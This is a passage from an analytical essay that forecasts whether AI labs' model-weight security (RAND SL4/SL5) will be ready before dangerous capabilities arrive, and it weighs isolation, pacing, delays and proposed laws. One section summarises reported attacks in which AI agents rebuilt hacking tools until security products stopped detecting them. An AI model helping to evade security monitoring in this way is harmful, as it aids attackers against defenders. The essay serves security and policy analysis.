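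A theft may not be enough to trigger an emergency security programme. *America's Superintelligence Project* contends that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab already. If that is true, years of spying have not been enough to start such a programme. The 2015 cybersecurity sprint came after the government had discovered and disclosed a breach, but a state that copies a model secretly may give its victim no reason to hurry.

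The 2026 discoveries in cryptography show another way a government may respond. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told US officials they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause the research, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

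When US officials feared a theft, one of their first steps was to slow the research. A lab can pause a project within days, while constructing a secure building takes years. An emergency could therefore shift the date when dangerous capabilities arrive more than the date when security is ready for them. The government may also have helped the labs with security in undisclosed ways, and the two companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

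The possibility of government help should change the forecast only slightly. If there is a one-in-five chance that an emergency programme starts in January 2027 and turns the middle case for SL4 into the fast one, the chance of a gap falls from 83% to about 78%. Even this estimate is generous, because a programme launched in response to a theft would come too late to protect the stolen model. The case for earlier help is stronger. Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 now, whether or not labs use them immediately, so that they are ready to install in an emergency programme.

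### Why a lab may put off strict isolation

On an isolated network, researchers have to wait for permission to bring in data or new tools, and they can't freely take their results out. They also share ideas with fewer colleagues. Safety research suffers too, because much of it consists of experiments on the newest models, which are the ones a lab most needs to restrict.

A small slowdown matters when rivals are close. Suppose isolation makes a lab's research 20% slower, and the lab is three months ahead of a rival that has not isolated anything. Its lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month, so the rival catches up after 15 months. If the lab waits a year before isolating its research, it avoids losing 2.4 months of progress, but its models stay exposed for that year.

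The lab bears all of the slowdown but only part of the harm from a theft, because a stolen model also endangers other people. Nevo gives this as one reason the market alone will not produce enough security. The other is that a company that invests heavily when its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the labs' safety plans, expects companies to abandon their current security plans because of the cost, and points out that all their safety policies allow it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make SL4 a recommendation to the industry fits that prediction.

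There is some evidence that labs can bear the burden of tighter security. Anthropic delayed its next model partly for security, and OpenAI interrupted research on Astra to move it to more isolated systems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced that delay and a new limit on its research. One morning's trading proves little, but it does not suggest that investors will always punish a lab for slowing down. Isolation may also become less disruptive as AI agents take over more of the research, since they can work inside the network and, unlike human staff, don't go home or carry phones.

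The biggest unknown is still how much isolation would slow labs down. Anthropic has not published a figure for the slowdown in its prototype isolated environments. A 5% slowdown would make early isolation easy to justify, but at 40%, labs would very likely wait until someone forced them to isolate. Mehta quotes the former security official Anne Neuberger as saying that labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". If every lab had to accept the same limits, none would fall behind its domestic rivals.

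Until then, the incentive to wait delays the security date, especially for SL5, which requires the strictest isolation. The National Archives, for instance, waited nearly five years to start installing its card readers. A forecaster should therefore check both when a lab has actually started each part of the work and how long the work should take.

### How a lab can lose a level without changing anything

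RAND's security levels are defined by the attackers they stop, so a lab with unchanged controls can drop from SL3 to SL2 as attackers improve. By the time a lab completes its SL4 plan, the plan may no longer be enough for SL4.

If AI lets each person do the work of ten, a team of ten in attacker class OC3 can do as much hacking as an OC4 operation of 100. The smaller team still lacks a state's spy network and protection from arrest, so it does not become a full OC4 attacker. But a lab that relied on such a team running out of time or skill would be less safe than before.

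In its September 2026 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic found that a sophisticated attack is no longer a reliable sign that a state is behind it. The report describes one group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, that used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its hacking tools and to rebuild any detected tool until it passed. Each new detection used to force attackers into slow manual work, but that advantage for defenders is shrinking. In another case, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

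Anthropic found no hackers using its Mythos-class models, which have strong safeguards against such use, so hackers apparently did not yet have the best tools, at least through Anthropic. That may change soon, since models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the leading ones at cyberattacks. The Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries' intelligence agencies, also expects AI to outpace current security practice within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*.

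Defenders have the same models as attackers, and labs have them first. In August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations wrote that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Some signatories sell AI tools for defence, so they gain from the warning, but the reasoning is sound. A lab could use its head start to get ahead of attackers, but only if it fixes the flaws it finds.

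Some controls should hold up much better than others as attackers improve. A cable that can carry only 5% of a model's weights in a year slows a brilliant attacker as much as an average one, though the brilliant attacker is more likely to find a way around it. How well software detects suspicious behaviour depends much more on the attacker's skill. Cryptography can fail suddenly. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found had always been there, so organisations were already less secure than they thought, and their protection weakened in practice once someone could find the flaws. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its defences rigorous but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

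This moves the forecast security date later, because a lab has to add controls to reach the same level. It may also raise the level that a threshold requires. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ for models that help with biological weapons, partly because it doubts that groups with few resources could carry out an OC3 theft. If AI gives those groups OC3 abilities, that reason no longer holds, and the model needs at least SL3. A threshold that seemed to have no gap could then have one, even though neither the model nor the lab's security had changed.

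A lab can also reach the required security level and later fall below it. Forecasters should therefore judge a lab against the attackers it faces at the time rather than against RAND's 2024 list of controls.

### Delaying the model

A lab that cannot finish its security sooner can still avoid a gap by delaying the dangerous model. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he proposed principles for a law and announced some voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing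 the frontier as a whole.

Not every kind of delay helps against theft, since a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

| What the lab delays | Capability date if this model is past the threshold | Capability date if a later model is the first past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Later | Later |
| Using the model for AI research | Unchanged | Probably later |
| Releasing it to the public | Unchanged | Little change |

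Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is an example of the first kind, and its new speed limit is an example of the second. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short and wants development to stop. Häggström imagines that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers can use the waiting time to prepare experiments or keep working with the previous model.

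The gap at SL4 is much longer than any of Anthropic's current delays. In the middle case, the median capability date is October 2027 and the median security date is August 2029. To make the two dates match, the lab would have to delay training by about 22 months, roughly 16 times as long as the present delay. Even then, the chance of a gap would be about even. A shorter delay would still help, because it would reduce the time in which someone could steal the model.

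A lab could instead promise not to train the model until its security reaches a stated level. If the security work overran, training would wait, so a lab that kept the promise would have no gap. But managers would face great pressure to declare the security good enough, particularly if their own staff assessed it. The lab would also have to predict which training run will produce the dangerous model, and if it guessed wrong, it would have the weights before the protection. Anthropic's plan to decide in January whether its security allows pretraining to resume is a mild version of this promise, with no published level.

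### Securing the lead before slowing down

A competing view is that a lab should secure its lead first. *Lock Down the Labs*, an older essay from Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead in AI is worth little if rivals can steal it. The essay criticises labs for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of national defence projects. It also treats research secrets as the more urgent problem, since labs may discover the key methods years before they train the model that uses them.

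A slowdown arguably depends on good security. A lab that is six months ahead can in principle spend those months on safety and still be first. But if a rival has already copied its methods and weights, the lab has no real lead, and the rival may overtake it as soon as it pauses.

SL4 will probably take at least two years, and a lab that kept racing until then would probably train the dangerous model while its security was still poor. It would be better to start with the measures that protect a lead soonest, such as dividing up research secrets and letting fewer people access the weights, and to postpone the most dangerous training runs. Both sides could accept this, although the lab would lose some of its lead.

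### What happens if only one lab stops

Anthropic's collective-action argument, that the least careful companies set the pace when others stop, also applies to security. If the leading lab delays its model for 22 months while a rival three months behind carries on, the rival will have an equivalent model after three months. For the other 19 months, the delay protects only the leader's copy, and a thief can steal the rival's instead, which may be less secure.

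Amodei also objects to a complete stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite a similar argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The argument is weaker if rivals depend on the leader. Some train their models on the leader's answers, and others may steal its ideas, so a delay at the leading lab could slow them too. It also matters whether rivals would carry on, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI wants to pace development as well. If the two companies made the same promise on the same day, each would lose less than if it acted alone, though Google, Chinese developers and others could still continue.

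In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) accepts that a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough, but still wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The pause could use up part of the American lead without bringing an agreement.

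Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, mainly because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. Closing the gap at SL4 would take only about two years in the middle case. An agreement that only gave labs time to secure their models might therefore be easier to reach, but it would still have to last several times as long as the American lead.

### Setting the pace by law

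The US government already slows the release of some models informally. VandeHei reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. But an agency can examine a model only after a lab has trained it, so these reviews come too late to delay when the lab first has that model's capabilities.

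*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress, all of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, in effect turning the administration's current practice into law. It would delay dangerous capabilities only if companies chose not to train models they might be unable to sell. They might train them anyway, because a model that automates research is valuable inside the lab even if no customer uses it.

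The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could directly delay the capability date. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028, more than eight months after the median capability date in the middle case. The Act could still shorten later gaps, such as one at SL5 for a more capable successor.

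Anthropic plans, by 15 January 2027, to publish its own proposals for controlling the pace of development or explain why it decided against them. The proposals would matter most to this forecast if they set conditions on training. A rule that stops a lab from training a model until an independent assessor confirms SL4 would make the arrival of new capabilities depend on security. A waiting period that begins after training would leave the new weights as exposed as current weights are.
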